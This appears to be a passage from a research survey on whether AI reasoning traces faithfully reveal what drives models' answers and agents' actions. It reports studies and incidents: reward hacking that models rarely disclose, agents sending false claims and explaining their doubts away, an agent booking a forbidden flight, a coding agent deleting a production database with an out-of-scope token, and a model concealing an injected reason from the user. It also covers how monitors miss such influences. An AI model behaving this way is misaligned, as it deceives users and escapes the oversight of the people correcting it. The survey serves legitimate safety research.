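A trace can also mislead by leaving something out. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) ran counterfactual experiments on ordinary prompts and found traces that left out important parts of a decision. It also found actions that a reader could not have predicted from the trace, even though the trace gave no false cause.

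### How a hidden influence can nudge the reasoning

These omissions are easier to understand if a hidden influence works through the reasoning, which Macar and colleagues call "nudged reasoning". As a model reasons, it repeatedly chooses which fact to mention, how to describe it and whether to go back and check. An influence that the model never mentions can slightly bias each of these choices towards one answer.

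One study tested whether written reasoning drives a model's answer, using multiple-choice questions that came with a hint at a wrong answer. The researchers selected 40 questions on which the hint changed a model's answers. For each question, they chose a reasoning trace that followed the hint without mentioning it. They copied the first sentence of the trace into a prompt that had no hint and let the model finish 100 times, then repeated this with the first two sentences, the first three and so on. The more of the trace they copied, the more often the model chose the hinted answer. The increase was usually gradual and not due to any single sentence. The hint also made the models less likely to reconsider, since they wrote "Wait" 30% less often when it was present.

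A deadline could have a large effect on an agent's action while hardly changing any one sentence of its reasoning. Suppose the agent in the billing case makes 21 independent choices as it reasons, each favouring either deleting the test or continuing the repair, and then does whatever most of them favour. If each choice is equally likely to go either way, the chance of deletion is 50%. If the deadline raises the chance that each choice favours deletion to 60%, the chance of deletion rises to about 83%. Real reasoning steps are not independent or equally important, so these figures only illustrate how small effects can add up.

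Every sentence in such a trace could be true even though the deadline affected which facts the agent mentioned and which checks it skipped. The agent might note that the comment calls the rules old, that two repairs have failed and that the other tests pass, but never check whether the migration has finished. Macar and colleagues found something similar when a model assessed the same resume under names suggesting different genders and ethnic groups. The name affected which considerations the model raised, and those considerations affected whether it recommended an interview.

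Whether written reasoning drives an action is a separate question from whether it reveals the action's causes. Zaman and Srivastava took reasoning that didn't mention a planted hint and replaced it with three dots. If the answer changed, they concluded that the model had relied on the reasoning and counted it as faithful by that measure. Their test is a fair objection to treating every omission as proof that the reasoning had no effect on the answer.

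### Arguing a doubt away before acting

Sometimes the trace does contain evidence against the agent's conclusion, along with an argument for setting it aside. *Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026) had agents assign work on behalf of employees in a simulated company. Two employees had privately refused to work with a colleague because of harassment, and only one of them could avoid him. Other agents kept asking the two employees' agents for reasons. They could not give the real reason without breaking a confidence, so many gave another, such as that their employee was especially well suited to the other task.

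Of 135 agents that ran on openly available models and tried to avoid the colleague, 41 made claims that contradicted what they had read. Twenty of them had acknowledged in their reasoning that the claim was false. Eighteen of those 20 found reasons to dismiss the doubt before sending the message, and 12 agents ended up treating the claim as true. One agent first reasoned that calling its employee "strong" for the task would contradict the evidence, but later concluded that the claim was "not a lie".

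Telling agents never to lie did not reduce false claims. In a separate comparison with 100 agents per condition, 30 made false claims with the instruction and 28 without it. The number that made a false claim without first acknowledging it was false rose from 9 without the instruction to 16 with it. Taraz and colleagues consider this a small effect, but it suggests that such an instruction may remove the admission without preventing the false claim. If so, a monitor that looked for admissions in the reasoning would catch fewer cases.

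The study used a single office scenario. Because the researchers observed the reasoning without intervening in it, they cannot say whether the agents needed these arguments to send the false claims or would have sent them anyway. A reader who skips to the end of such a trace would think the agent believes its claim, and only the earlier part shows that it had reason not to.

*Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (Jiang and Tang, 2026) studied agents whose goals conflicted with a rule. In one task, an agent had to get a traveller to Tokyo by 9 a.m. without flying. It searched for trains, found that the fastest would arrive five hours late, and confirmed that no permitted route would work. It then reasoned that following the policy would lead to failure and that the urgency justified booking a flight "as an exception". Across the study's tasks, greater pressure reduced GPT-4o's rule-following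 score from 0.711 to 0.545 and raised its rate of reaching the goal from 0.609 to 0.690. Asking it to review its plan for violations before acting lowered the rule-following score slightly further, to 0.529.

In the Tokyo case, the reasoning that Jiang and Tang describe as rationalisation may have identified the real cause of the agent's action. When they removed the signs of urgency, the agent met the same dead end but refused to book a flight. Urgency therefore affected the agent's decision, and the trace mentioned it. The argument was a bad reason to break the rule, but it could still be a faithful account of why the agent broke it. Jiang and Tang measured rationalisation with a score that GPT-4o assigned after reading the traces, which cannot distinguish a bad excuse from a false explanation. Investigators of the 2026 break-ins also described agents explaining away evidence that their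 targets were real.

If the agent in the billing case had written that it would treat the test as obsolete because time was short, the user would at least have learned about the deadline. A trace with only the comment as the reason may be less informative, even though it looks more respectable.

### What is known about coding agents

Very few published experiments change a coding agent's reasoning mid-run and measure what it does next. One likely obstacle is that the vendors of the most widely used agents hide the raw reasoning, so outside researchers can edit it only in openly available models. *CausalFlow* (2026) uses a similar method, replacing one step of a failed agent run (either reasoning or a tool call) and rerunning the rest to see whether the task then succeeds. This identifies steps whose replacement could repair the run, but it does not test whether the agent's stated reasons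 were its real ones.

Experiments on other agents suggest that reasoning can strongly influence actions. *Agentic Critical Training* (2026) inserted a plausible but wrong argument before an agent chose between two actions in a simulated household. The original model followed the argument 81.75% of the time. After training that taught it to judge actions critically, it followed the argument 28.25% of the time. How far an agent follows its reasoning therefore depends partly on how its developers trained it, and a result for one model may not hold for another.

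Mouseli and Moayedi's file-system agents are the closest equivalent to coding agents. At saved points in the runs, the researchers replaced only the reasoning before the next command. Qwen3-8B broke the rule in 6% of its attempts to move or delete a file when it kept its own reasoning, 49% when the reasoning was removed, and 47% when dots replaced it. Substituting a correct table of which files were locked still left the rate at 32%, so the reasoning did more than supply that information.

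They then made pairs of histories that differed only in whether one file was locked, and swapped the reasoning between them. Qwen3-8B never moved the locked file when given the reasoning written for the locked version. When given the reasoning written for the unlocked version, it moved the file in 43 of 114 pairs, almost exactly as often as when the file was unlocked. Qwen3.5-9B did much the same in this test, but swapping the reasoning had little effect on it in a harder version where the file had been locked or unlocked since the agent last saw its state.

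Mouseli and Moayedi also edited only the sentences in the reasoning that stated whether the file was locked. The agent's decision to move the file changed in just one pair. It apparently followed the conclusion and plan in the trace, even when the stated fact no longer supported them. Like the blackmail experiment, this result suggests that the plan in a trace can influence the action more than the reasons given for it.

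Both models are small, and the task is far simpler than work on a real codebase. If the pattern holds for coding agents, writing "I'll delete the test" would influence the deletion more than writing "the test is obsolete". An engineer could then use the stated plan to predict the agent's next action, but would need to check the stated reason separately.

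## How often do stated reasons miss the real influence?

Checking a stated reason requires knowing what really influenced the model, which nobody knows in an ordinary run. Researchers therefore plant an influence themselves, as Young did by adding hints to exam questions. Many of the best-known figures on unfaithful reasoning come from experiments of this kind, called hint tests.

### How a hint test works

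The test has four steps:

1. Ask the model a question, usually a multiple-choice one, and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a different answer, such as a line reporting that a Stanford professor favours option A.
3. Keep only the questions on which the model switched to the hinted answer.
4. Read the reasoning for those questions and count how often it gives the hint as a reason.

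Turpin and colleagues introduced the method in 2023. According to Young, they added biasing features to prompts, such as an answer attributed to an authority, and these features changed the models' answers but never appeared in their reasoning. The blog post *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* explains that this rules out the simple picture in which the question produces the reasoning and the reasoning alone produces the answer. It doesn't show that the reasoning had no effect.

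Stated reasons can also omit influences that nobody planted. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (Luo, Nahian and colleagues, 2026) reproduces an example in which GPT-3.5 had to choose between two candidates for a nursing job. It preferred candidate B, a woman, in 74% of 100 attempts. With the candidates' genders swapped and nothing else changed, it preferred candidate A, now the woman, in 70%. Its explanations usually cited the candidates' skills and age, and never their gender.

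### The 2025 results

Chen and colleagues applied the test to two reasoning models that are now well out of date, and Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) summarises the results. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it had used 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39%. For the more worrying hints, which told the model that it had gained unauthorised access to the answer, the figures were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1.

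Traces that left out the hint were substantially longer on average than traces that mentioned it, so the models did not seem to be omitting it for brevity. Chen and colleagues also trained an earlier version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on hard maths and coding problems, hoping it would rely more on its reasoning and so reveal more. The rate at which it disclosed the hints it used rose at first but levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another.

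In a further experiment, models were trained in settings with a scoring flaw that rewarded them for choosing a wrong answer that a hint pointed to. The models learned to exploit the flaw in over 99% of cases. In most of the settings, they mentioned it less than 2% of the time, and they often argued that the wrong answer was right.

### Correcting for chance

A model sometimes changes its answer when asked the same question twice. If it happens to land on the hinted answer, there is no influence for it to mention. Chen and colleagues therefore divide the raw score by α, the estimated share of switches that the hint caused. In the form that Luo and colleagues give,

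score = min{ (1/α) × (switches whose reasoning credits the hint) / (all switches to the hinted answer), 1 }

The estimate of α rests on an assumption, which is that a model changing its answer for unrelated reasons is equally likely to land on any other option. If a question has *n* options, *n* − 2 of them are neither the original answer nor the hinted one, and the hint gives the model no reason to move to those. Let *p* be the share of questions on which the model switches to the hinted answer, and *q* the share on which it switches to one of the *n* − 2 others. Chance then accounts for a share of about *q*/(*n* − 2) moving to the hinted answer, so

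α = 1 − *q* / ((*n* − 2) × *p*)

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions with four options each. After researchers add hints, it switches to the hinted answer on 200 questions and to one of the two remaining options on 80. That is an average of 40 switches to each unhinted option, so about 40 of the 200 switches to the hinted answer would be due to chance. The estimated share not due to chance, α, is 1 − 0.08/(2 × 0.2) = 0.8. If the model's reasoning mentions relying on the hint in 48 of the 200 cases, the raw score is 24% and the corrected score is 0.24/0.8 = 30%.

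The assumption fails badly when the hint is correct. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, reports running Claude 3.7 Sonnet twice on 198 hard science questions without hints. The model got 52 wrong the first time, and got 16 of those (about 31%) right the second time. All 16 changes were to the correct answer rather than spread evenly over the options. If half of the 200 switches in the example would have happened without a hint, α should be 0.5 and the score 48%. A test with correct hints can therefore make a model look considerably less faithful than it is.

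Later designs avoid much of this problem. *CRoS* (2026) uses only wrong hints, on questions the model otherwise answers correctly. Its questions are also open-ended, so the model is unlikely to give the hinted answer by chance.

### Newer models, and the effect of the judge

In March 2026, Young published the widest test of openly available models, which gave 12 models six kinds of hints, all pointing to wrong answers. The models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times. Their reasoning acknowledged the hint in 39.7% of switches for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash, the lowest rate, and 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, the highest. Model size explained little of the difference.

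Models also acknowledged some kinds of hint more often than others, and they mentioned hints that looked like cheating most. They acknowledged the hint in 79.4% of cases when it gave an answer supposedly obtained through unauthorised access, and in 77.7% when it showed what an automated grader expected. The rate fell to 53.9% when the hint cited a professor, and to 35.5% when it claimed that the model had chosen the same answer in an earlier conversation.

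Young found that DeepSeek R1 acknowledged 74.8% of the hints, nearly twice the 39% that Chen and colleagues had found. Young's hints were more explicit, which may have made them easier to mention, but the figure also depends on the grading method. In most hint tests, another model reads each trace and judges whether the tested model credited the hint. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, the 12 models together acknowledged 69.7% of the hints. With a combination of keyword searches and a panel of three other models, the figure was 82.6%. For Qwen3.5-27B, the two methods gave 68.3% and 98.9%.

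A replication from August 2026 ran the original test on thirty models (ten from Anthropic, fourteen from OpenAI and Google, and six openly available ones), and all thirty still followed wrong hints. This corrected a claim in Anthropic's system cards, the documents that describe each new model's behaviour and safety tests. Anthropic had suggested there that hint tests no longer worked because newer Claude models had largely stopped using hints, in some settings "essentially not at all". The newer Claude models did follow wrong hints less often than older ones, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 still followed a small square marking the wrong option on 24% of questions. It hardly responded to a user's opinion, and the wrong hint that influenced it most was a snippet of leaked grading code.

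All thirty models disclosed wrong hints more often than correct ones, with a median gap of 34 percentage points. Some of the gap arose because models found the right answer without the hint. When the replication dropped every question that a model had answered correctly in any of five attempts without a hint, the gap shrank to 19 points but remained for every model. One likely reason is that a model can usually give a good argument for a correct answer without mentioning the hint. Young cites Cornish and Rogers, who found a wider gap in logic puzzles, where R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints and less than 2% of helpful ones.

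This is mildly good news for users, who mostly need to know about the influences that cause a model's mistakes. The GPT-5.6 models, the newest from OpenAI in the test, were an exception. They followed wrong hints more often than most models and rarely disclosed them, although the judge could read only summaries of their reasoning.

The replication could not reproduce the original results for R1. The model followed wrong hints far less often than Chen and colleagues had reported, and it is unclear why. R1 also scored as far more faithful than in the original study when Claude Opus 4.8 was the judge. When Claude 3 Opus, a model from around the time of that study, judged the same transcripts, the score came close to the published one. In one case, R1 reasoned its way to option B on a contract law question, then noted that the question's metadata also gave B. Claude 3 Opus judged that R1 had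 relied on the metadata, while Claude Opus 4.8 judged that R1 had only used it to confirm its answer.

Reading the trace more carefully can't settle that disagreement, because the judge still has to guess from text whether R1 would have chosen B without the metadata. Comparisons between models are fairly safe when the same judge has graded them all on the same hints, but a figure such as 25% or 90% means little unless the reader knows which hints and judge produced it.

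### When the stated reason makes little difference

A model can also emphasise a factor that hardly affects its decision. Luo and colleagues call such an explanation unsound rather than incomplete. An ordinary hint test can't detect this error, because it only measures whether the explanation omits a cause.

*Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (Tafveez, 2026) tested for both errors. Four models chose whether to launch a system, such as a medical or fraud-detection tool, or inspect the safety evidence first. A successful launch earned 100 points, a failure after launch lost 150, and cancelling earned nothing. Inspecting could deduct up to 60 points. The prompt also gave the probability that an inspection would find a problem and how severe such problems tended to be.

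Tafveez took cases in which a model had skipped the inspection, then changed one factor at a time and asked again. The ranges below cover all four models, except in the last row.

| Change to the prompt | Model now inspects | Explanation mentions the change |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection becomes free | 91–100% | 97–100% |
| Possible problem becomes more severe | 79–100% | 84–100% |
| A named report to search for replaces scattered records | 48–80% | 20–68% |
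| Probability of a problem rises to 70% (Claude Sonnet 4.6 only) | 30% | 92–97% |

The third row shows the familiar error, in which a change of presentation alters many decisions but often goes unmentioned. The last row shows the opposite error, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost always mentioning the higher probability but usually sticking to its decision.

A model that weighed the expected points would have responded more strongly to the probability of a problem. If every problem led to a failed launch, launching without an inspection would be worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 150 = 75 points when that probability is 10%, and 0.3 × 100 − 0.7 × 150 = −75 points when it is 70%. Nearly all the explanations used this kind of reasoning, so a reader would expect the probability to matter a lot.

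Sonnet's explanations were a poor guide to which change would alter its decision, but mentioning a factor is not the same as calling it decisive. Sonnet may have considered the probability and found that the cost outweighed it. A changed number is also easier to mention than a changed description. Tafveez chose cases in which Sonnet had already declined to inspect, so the 30% doesn't describe its behaviour in general. Across the main set of scenarios, raising the probability from 10% to 70% increased Sonnet's inspections from 60% to 81%. Claude Opus 4.8 changed its decision in 66% of the selected cases.

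Requiring models to disclose what influenced them can make them more likely to report influences that weren't there. In one study of 11 models, this requirement got them to report hints, but they also reported hints that weren't there, and their answers became less accurate.

### Is an omission a false reason?

Zaman and Srivastava object that hint tests count incomplete explanations as unfaithful. In their hint tests on three small models, at least 80% of the traces did not mention the hint. But in the dots test described earlier, replacing those traces changed the answer in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in 60% of cases in one setting.

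They also asked whether a model that omits a hint once would mention it if it tried again. Their measure, faithful@k, estimates the chance that at least one of *k* traces mentions the hint. If a model follows the hint in *n* runs on a question and mentions it in *c* of them, then

faithful@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. For a model that mentions the hint in two of 20 runs, faithful@1 is 0.10 and faithful@10 is about 0.76.

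When the hint was a professor's opinion, one of the small models reached nearly 0.9 with 16 traces, but the other two stayed below 0.5. When the hint was hidden in metadata or marked with black squares, extra traces made almost no difference. Zaman and Srivastava conclude that omissions of the professor's opinion were largely due to incompleteness, since the model could mention the hint but didn't every time.

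This evidence is weaker than it looks. The measure rises with *k* whenever a model mentions the hint in even a few of its runs. A model with a 10% chance of mentioning it in each run has an 81% chance of doing so at least once in 16 runs. If the chance per run is 0.1%, the chance over 16 runs is under 2%. The steep and flat curves could therefore reflect only different rates of disclosure. Zaman and Srivastava also attribute omissions to tight length limits, but they sampled more traces, not longer ones, and Anthropic found that traces with omissions were longer than those without. Users also normally see only one run, so they would miss a mention that appears in another.

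Their better evidence separates two routes by which a hint can affect an answer. To measure the direct route, they add the hint to the prompt but keep the reasoning that the model wrote without it. To measure the route through the reasoning, they leave the hint out of the prompt and insert the reasoning that the model wrote with it. Writing P(prompt, reasoning) for the probability of the hinted answer,

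direct effect = P(hinted, original) − P(original, original)

indirect effect = P(original, hinted) − P(original, original)

With the professor hint, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for all three models on all three sets of questions, although the reasoning never mentioned the professor. This agrees with the earlier finding that copying a trace into a prompt without the hint also transfers the hint's influence. With the metadata hint, which gives the answer away, the direct effect was generally larger, and "rationalisation" describes the reasoning more fairly.

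The judge in these experiments was poor. Only 36% of the traces it marked as mentioning the hint actually did, and it found only 31% of all the traces that mentioned the hint. Zaman and Srivastava repeated the dots test on traces that contained none of the hint's words and reached the same conclusion.

*Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* suggests that a model might leave out a hint that has shaped its reasoning because acknowledging the hint may not help it reach an answer, whereas most sentences in a trace do.

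An omission doesn't prove that the rest of the trace is false, but it can still mislead a reader. Luo and colleagues took questions on which a hint had changed a model's answer. They then had a second model predict how the first would answer a related question. For Gemma-4-12B, one of the two models they tested, the predictions were less accurate with its explanation than without it. Predictions for the other model were also less accurate with its explanation, but that difference could have been due to chance.

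### Hints that a model has to work out

METR objects that the usual hints are too easy to use. A model can use a hint like "the answer is A" without writing anything down, so there is little reason to expect its written reasoning to mention the hint. If the model has to work out what the hint means, at least some of that work should appear in the written reasoning.

METR tested whether a model's written reasoning reveals its use of a clue. It wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty to maths problems with whole-number answers. In one, a message attached to a code change gave the answer as the length of a Latin phrase plus 4,002, so the model had to count the phrase's 54 characters and do the addition. The model had failed each problem in all of ten attempts, so a correct answer almost certainly came from the clue. In 21,272 runs, the clue was too hard for the model to use without written reasoning.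 METR found only three of those runs in which the model plausibly neither showed its steps nor mentioned the clue.

The post *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks* reports tests of 11 models from six families. The models often followed simple hints without disclosing them, but they rarely followed hints that required calculation. The models most easily swayed by hints were not the ones that concealed them most. GPT-5.5 concealed the most but was only moderately easy to sway.

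These results are consistent with Anthropic's finding that models disclosed hints less often on harder questions, because a hard question can come with a trivial hint. In that case, the model has more reason to use the hint and still doesn't need to write about it.

METR's figure of three depends on a lenient standard. A trace passed if it showed every major step, even if it gave a false source for them. A model that claimed to have seen the numbers in a dream, and then did the clue's calculation in full, would pass. When METR required the trace to acknowledge the clue, models were not reliably faithful even on complex clues. The traces showed how the model calculated its answer much more reliably than where it got the calculation, which is often what people want to know when they ask "why?"

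A reader can still detect an influence that the trace never mentions. METR gave the question, the reasoning and the answer, but not the prompt, to OpenAI's o3, which identified 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the runs that didn't. An answer to a hard maths problem is suspicious if there is little relevant working, regardless of any explanation in the trace.

That accuracy probably would not hold in ordinary use. Claude 3.7 Sonnet ignored many of the clues more than 85% of the time, so METR used a prompt that pressed the models to use them. This made some of the reasoning odd and easier to spot. The runs without clues also used easier problems.

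### From exam questions to coding runs

None of these experiments tested a coding agent, so their percentages should not be applied to one. But for coding agents too, a factor's absence from a trace is only weak evidence that it had no effect. Both early and recent hint tests found traces that omitted factors that had an effect, and neither Zaman and Srivastava nor METR denies that this happens. If the reasoning in the billing case never mentions the five o'clock deadline, the deadline may still have been a cause of the deletion. If the reasoning does mention it, Tafveez's results are a reason not to assume that it was decisive.

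METR's argument suggests that a reasoning trace is more likely to reveal cheating that requires planning. For example, an agent has to plan code that recognises a test and returns the expected output, so its reasoning will probably show the plan. A simple shortcut such as deleting a test needs no such plan, so an agent can take it for reasons it never writes down.

The experiment with flawed scoring most closely resembles how developers train coding agents, since automated tests can also reward bad work. Its models learned during training to exploit a flaw, and they disclosed this far less often than Young's models disclosed hints about a grader. Coding agents might be just as unlikely to mention habits they learned this way, although results from multiple-choice questions can't establish the rate for coding agents. Penalising models for what they write in their traces is a risky remedy,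 because they can learn to leave the unwanted behaviour out of the trace while continuing to do it.

Coding agents also get most of their information through tools, by reading files, logs and discussions, whereas a typical hint test puts the hint in the user's message. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested whether this difference matters. They asked 15 openly available models for views on matters such as a county's vote on resettling refugees, and put the same cue about the user's preferences either in the user's message or in a tool's output. Some cues summarised the preference, and others were raw material, such as emails, from which the model had to infer it.

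They then measured how often a model followed the preference without recording any decision to do so:

unstated following = (share of answers that follow the cue) × (1 − share of those whose reasoning records the decision)

A model that follows the cue half the time and records the decision in 40% of those cases follows the cue without recording the decision 30% of the time (0.5 × 0.6). This rate was 3 to 21 percentage points higher for cues from tools in all 15 models. It also tended to be higher for cues that the model had to infer than for summaries.

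Hint tests that use only the user's message may therefore understate how often agents leave out what influenced them. The experiment used opinion questions and a single tool call that the researchers had written in advance, so it was quite different from a coding run. An agent also has an obvious reason to mention a code comment that supports what it did, so the result seems more relevant to material such as an issue thread that reveals which outcome a manager hopes for.

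These influences were also much harder to detect than METR's clues. Gema and colleagues had GPT-5.6-Luna read transcripts and rate how much each answer had been tailored to the user. It rated a tailored answer higher than an untailored one about 72% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Seeing the reasoning improved its ratings slightly when the cue was in the user's message, but made no detectable difference when the cue came from a tool.

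Instructing models to disclose what influenced them does not reliably fix the problem. Gema and colleagues told the models to attribute each relevant piece of information to its source and explain how it had shaped the answer. With this instruction, the gap between how open models were about cues from tools and about cues in user messages narrowed in seven models and widened in four. In some of the seven, it narrowed mainly because the models became less open about cues in the user's message.

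Luo and colleagues told two models to ignore any opinion the user expressed. Some answers still switched to the user's suggestion, and the reasoning behind those switches almost never gave the suggestion as a reason. Qwen3.5-9B's disclosure score fell from 0.225 to 0.019, and Gemma-4-12B's fell from 0.120 to zero. A team that tells its coding agent not to let deadlines affect its work should therefore not take the agent's silence about deadlines as a sign that the instruction worked.

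## What does an agent's answer draw on when it is asked afterwards?

On April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car rental firms use for reservations, payments and customer records. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, described the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, where developers test changes before customers see them, when it ran into a credential mismatch. It tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider, using an access token it found in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web domains and didn't know it also allowed deletions. The deletion took nine seconds and also removed the backups, which Railway kept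 on the same volume. The company recovered its data two days later, according to *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized* (Mallett, 2026).

When Crane asked the agent why it did it, the agent listed the rules it had broken and the checks it had skipped. Crane presents this reply as a confession, "the agent on the record, in writing". Such replies are not unusual. Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *'I broke something'* that in September a Claude Code agent deleted 48,000 files in under two minutes and then apologised.

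The PocketOS reply contains several kinds of statement, and the agent could not have known all of them equally well.

| What the agent wrote | Where it could have come from |
|---|---|
| It broke rules against guessing and against destructive commands | The agent's instructions, which it quoted |
| Nobody asked it to delete anything, and it did not read Railway's documentation | The transcript, which would show any such request or reading |
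| It deleted the volume to "fix" the credential mismatch | The transcript shows the mismatch, but the motive is an inference unless the agent's reasoning stated it |
| It guessed that the deletion would affect only staging | The reasoning before the command, if the agent could still read it, or a reconstruction |

An engineer with the transcript could have written the first two rows. The last two are about causes, and Crane's account doesn't include the reasoning that would help check them. The word "guessed" is also a little suspicious. The agent may have guessed, or it may have taken the word from the rule it had just quoted, which was never to guess.

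The agent's confession doesn't explain why the rules failed to stop it. One of the rules it quoted forbids destructive commands in git, the program that tracks versions of code. Deleting a Railway volume is not a git command, so the rule's narrow wording may be part of the explanation, but the agent treated the rule as plainly broken. In the reply Crane quotes, the agent also never mentions the token, without which the command would have failed. Crane's proposals for preventing a repeat include tokens with narrower permissions and a confirmation step that an agent can't complete, both of which address weaknesses the agent left out of its confession.

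### Four sources for an answer

An agent can draw on the transcript, as the PocketOS agent clearly did. But the same words could also come from general knowledge. Models learn from many texts in which people explain their mistakes, including engineers' reports on failed systems, which often list the checks that someone should have made. A model could therefore write a convincing confession for almost any accident, even if it knew little about its cause.

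The third source is the question itself, from which the agent can learn which action needs explaining and often how the user feels about it. Crane doesn't give the exact words of his question, so we can't tell how much they contributed to the tone of the reply. Gizmodo's *Claude-Powered Agent Apparently Deletes Company Database, Debases Itself Further in Confession* links the tone to the obsequiousness of the models behind consumer chatbots. If that is right, an angry user might get a harsher confession that is no more accurate.

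The fourth possible source is the model's activations. When a model writes a new token, it can use the activations it computed for earlier ones. If the same model still has the same text in its context, these include the activations that led to the deletion. They could carry information about the cause that a human reader of the transcript doesn't have, though they aren't a separate memory of the decision. Some experiments suggest that models can sometimes use this information when they explain themselves.

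In the billing case, the agent could produce the same sentence, "the test was obsolete", from any of these sources. It might be repeating the comment in the test file, giving the usual reason programmers delete tests, or reporting something that its activations preserved.

### Is an explanation just another output?

Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, argues that these answers are not explanations. When a user asks a model to explain an output, the model runs again and predicts more tokens, without inspecting the process that produced the first output. A real explanation, in Sarkar's sense, would refer to things like the training data, weights or activations involved, and the model's answer can't reflect that information if the model can't access it. Sarkar therefore calls such answers "exoplanations", because they come from outside the process they are meant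 to describe, and considers them "outputs like any other".

Sarkar gives the example of New York lawyers who filed a brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had invented. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and it replied that they were and that legal databases contained them. The lawyer was asking about facts, not reasons, but the example shows the danger of treating a second answer from the same model as an independent check. Sarkar suggests that a model asked to explain itself should warn users that it can't, then offer arguments for and against its answer.

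Sarkar is right that an explanation is another output, but outputs can carry information about what caused them. Engineers rely on a program's error message, which is also an output, because it changes with the fault. An agent's answer is informative in the same way if the agent gives a reason more often when that reason caused its action than when it didn't.

Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 50% chance that the deadline contributed to the deletion of the billing test. Write *D* for "the deadline contributed" and *M* for "the agent mentions the deadline". After a mention, the probability becomes

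P(*D* | *M*) = P(*M* | *D*) × P(*D*) / [P(*M* | *D*) × P(*D*) + P(*M* | not *D*) × P(not *D*)]

If the deadline contributed in 50% of cases, and agents mention it in 60% of those cases and 20% of the others, a mention raises the probability that it contributed to 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.1) = 75%. If the agent doesn't mention it, the probability falls to about 33%. But if agents mention the deadline 60% of the time whether or not it contributed, the probability stays at 50% either way. These rates are invented, but real ones can be measured, so pointing out that an answer is an output doesn't settle how informative it is.

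Sarkar's stronger claim holds only if the model has no access to information about its own processing, which Sarkar doesn't establish. Even without such access, an agent could infer the right cause from the transcript, as an engineer might. Sarkar's standard is also stricter than most users need. Someone who asks why the agent deleted a test wants to know whether the comment or the deadline mattered, not which weights were involved. Sarkar acknowledges that people's explanations of their own behaviour rarely mention neurons and still work well enough in everyday life.

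The argument still supports giving an agent's explanation of its actions no special authority until someone has shown that it reflects what caused them.

### Thought Injection

Nobody knows exactly what caused the PocketOS deletion, so nobody can check whether the confession is accurate. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* by supplying the cause themselves. Using a method they call Thought Injection, they inserted a sentence into a model's reasoning trace, checked whether the model's answer changed, and then asked it why.

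The researchers wrote 50 requests for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. Each list had one item that the models almost always included, such as Albert Einstein for the scientists. The researchers inserted a sentence into the model's reasoning with an instruction to leave that item out and a reason for doing so. For Einstein, the extreme reason was that he was human and "I hate human", and the plausible one was that pseudoscientific groups had misused his name. The model then continued the reasoning as if it had written the sentence itself.

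Hao and colleagues tested three openly available models, running each request 100 times with no inserted reason, 100 times with the extreme reason and 100 times with the plausible one. This produced 45,000 samples, 30,000 of them with an inserted reason. They then asked the model "Why didn't you mention Einstein in your list?", or the equivalent for the other lists. Another model judged whether each reply disclosed the inserted reason. On a sample of 500 replies, its judgments matched the majority of three human judges 93.6% of the time.

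| | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists with the usual item, nothing inserted | 99.7% | 99.8% | 99.6% |
| Lists with the usual item, extreme reason inserted | 26.4% | 8.1% | 7.8% |
| Lists with the usual item, plausible reason inserted | 43.6% | 7.1% | 13.9% |
| Replies that disclosed the extreme reason | 5.1% | 17.9% | 1.0% |
| Replies that disclosed the plausible reason | 35.3% | 70.9% | 14.2% |

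The inserted text clearly changed the lists. When asked why, the models failed to disclose the extreme reason 92% of the time on average, and the plausible reason about 60% of the time. The paper's headline figure of over 90% therefore applies to only half of the 30,000 follow-ups.

Many replies gave a different reason, such as that the list favoured scientists who did most of their work in the 20th century or that it aimed for a variety of fields. These plausible reasons are unlikely to be why Einstein was missing, because the same request without the insertion produced him almost every time.

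The paper is unclear about which runs received the follow-up question. One passage describes asking it only when the answer had changed, and another describes asking it after all 30,000 runs. If all the runs received it, in some of them the model was asked to explain the absence of an item it had listed, so it had nothing to disclose. Counting only the changed answers would then raise DeepSeek-R1's disclosure of plausible reasons from 35% to as much as 63%. Its disclosure of extreme reasons would rise only to about 7%, and the average non-disclosure of extreme reasons would still be just over 90%.

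By the earlier test, an admission in this experiment is very informative, because a model would hardly ever claim to have left out Einstein because it hated humans unless something had given it the idea. Failing to mention the reason is much less informative. If an engineer thought there was a 50% chance that someone had inserted the extreme reason, a reply that didn't mention it would lower that only to about 48%. With Qwen3-235B and the plausible reason, it would fall to about 23%. How much a user can conclude from an omission therefore depends on the model and on how plausible the omitted reason is.

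### Why the models did not disclose the reason

The models still seem to have had their old reasoning available when they were asked the follow-up. Some systems remove it before then, which would have left the models with nothing to disclose, but Qwen3-235B could hardly have named the plausible reason 71% of the time without seeing it. In one of the transcripts that Hao and colleagues print, DeepSeek-R1 recalled the inserted reason in its new reasoning, wrote "I can't reveal that irrational bias", and planned an academic-sounding answer. In another, it recast the omission as a deliberately provocative choice. A user who saw only the final answers would have found both reasonable.

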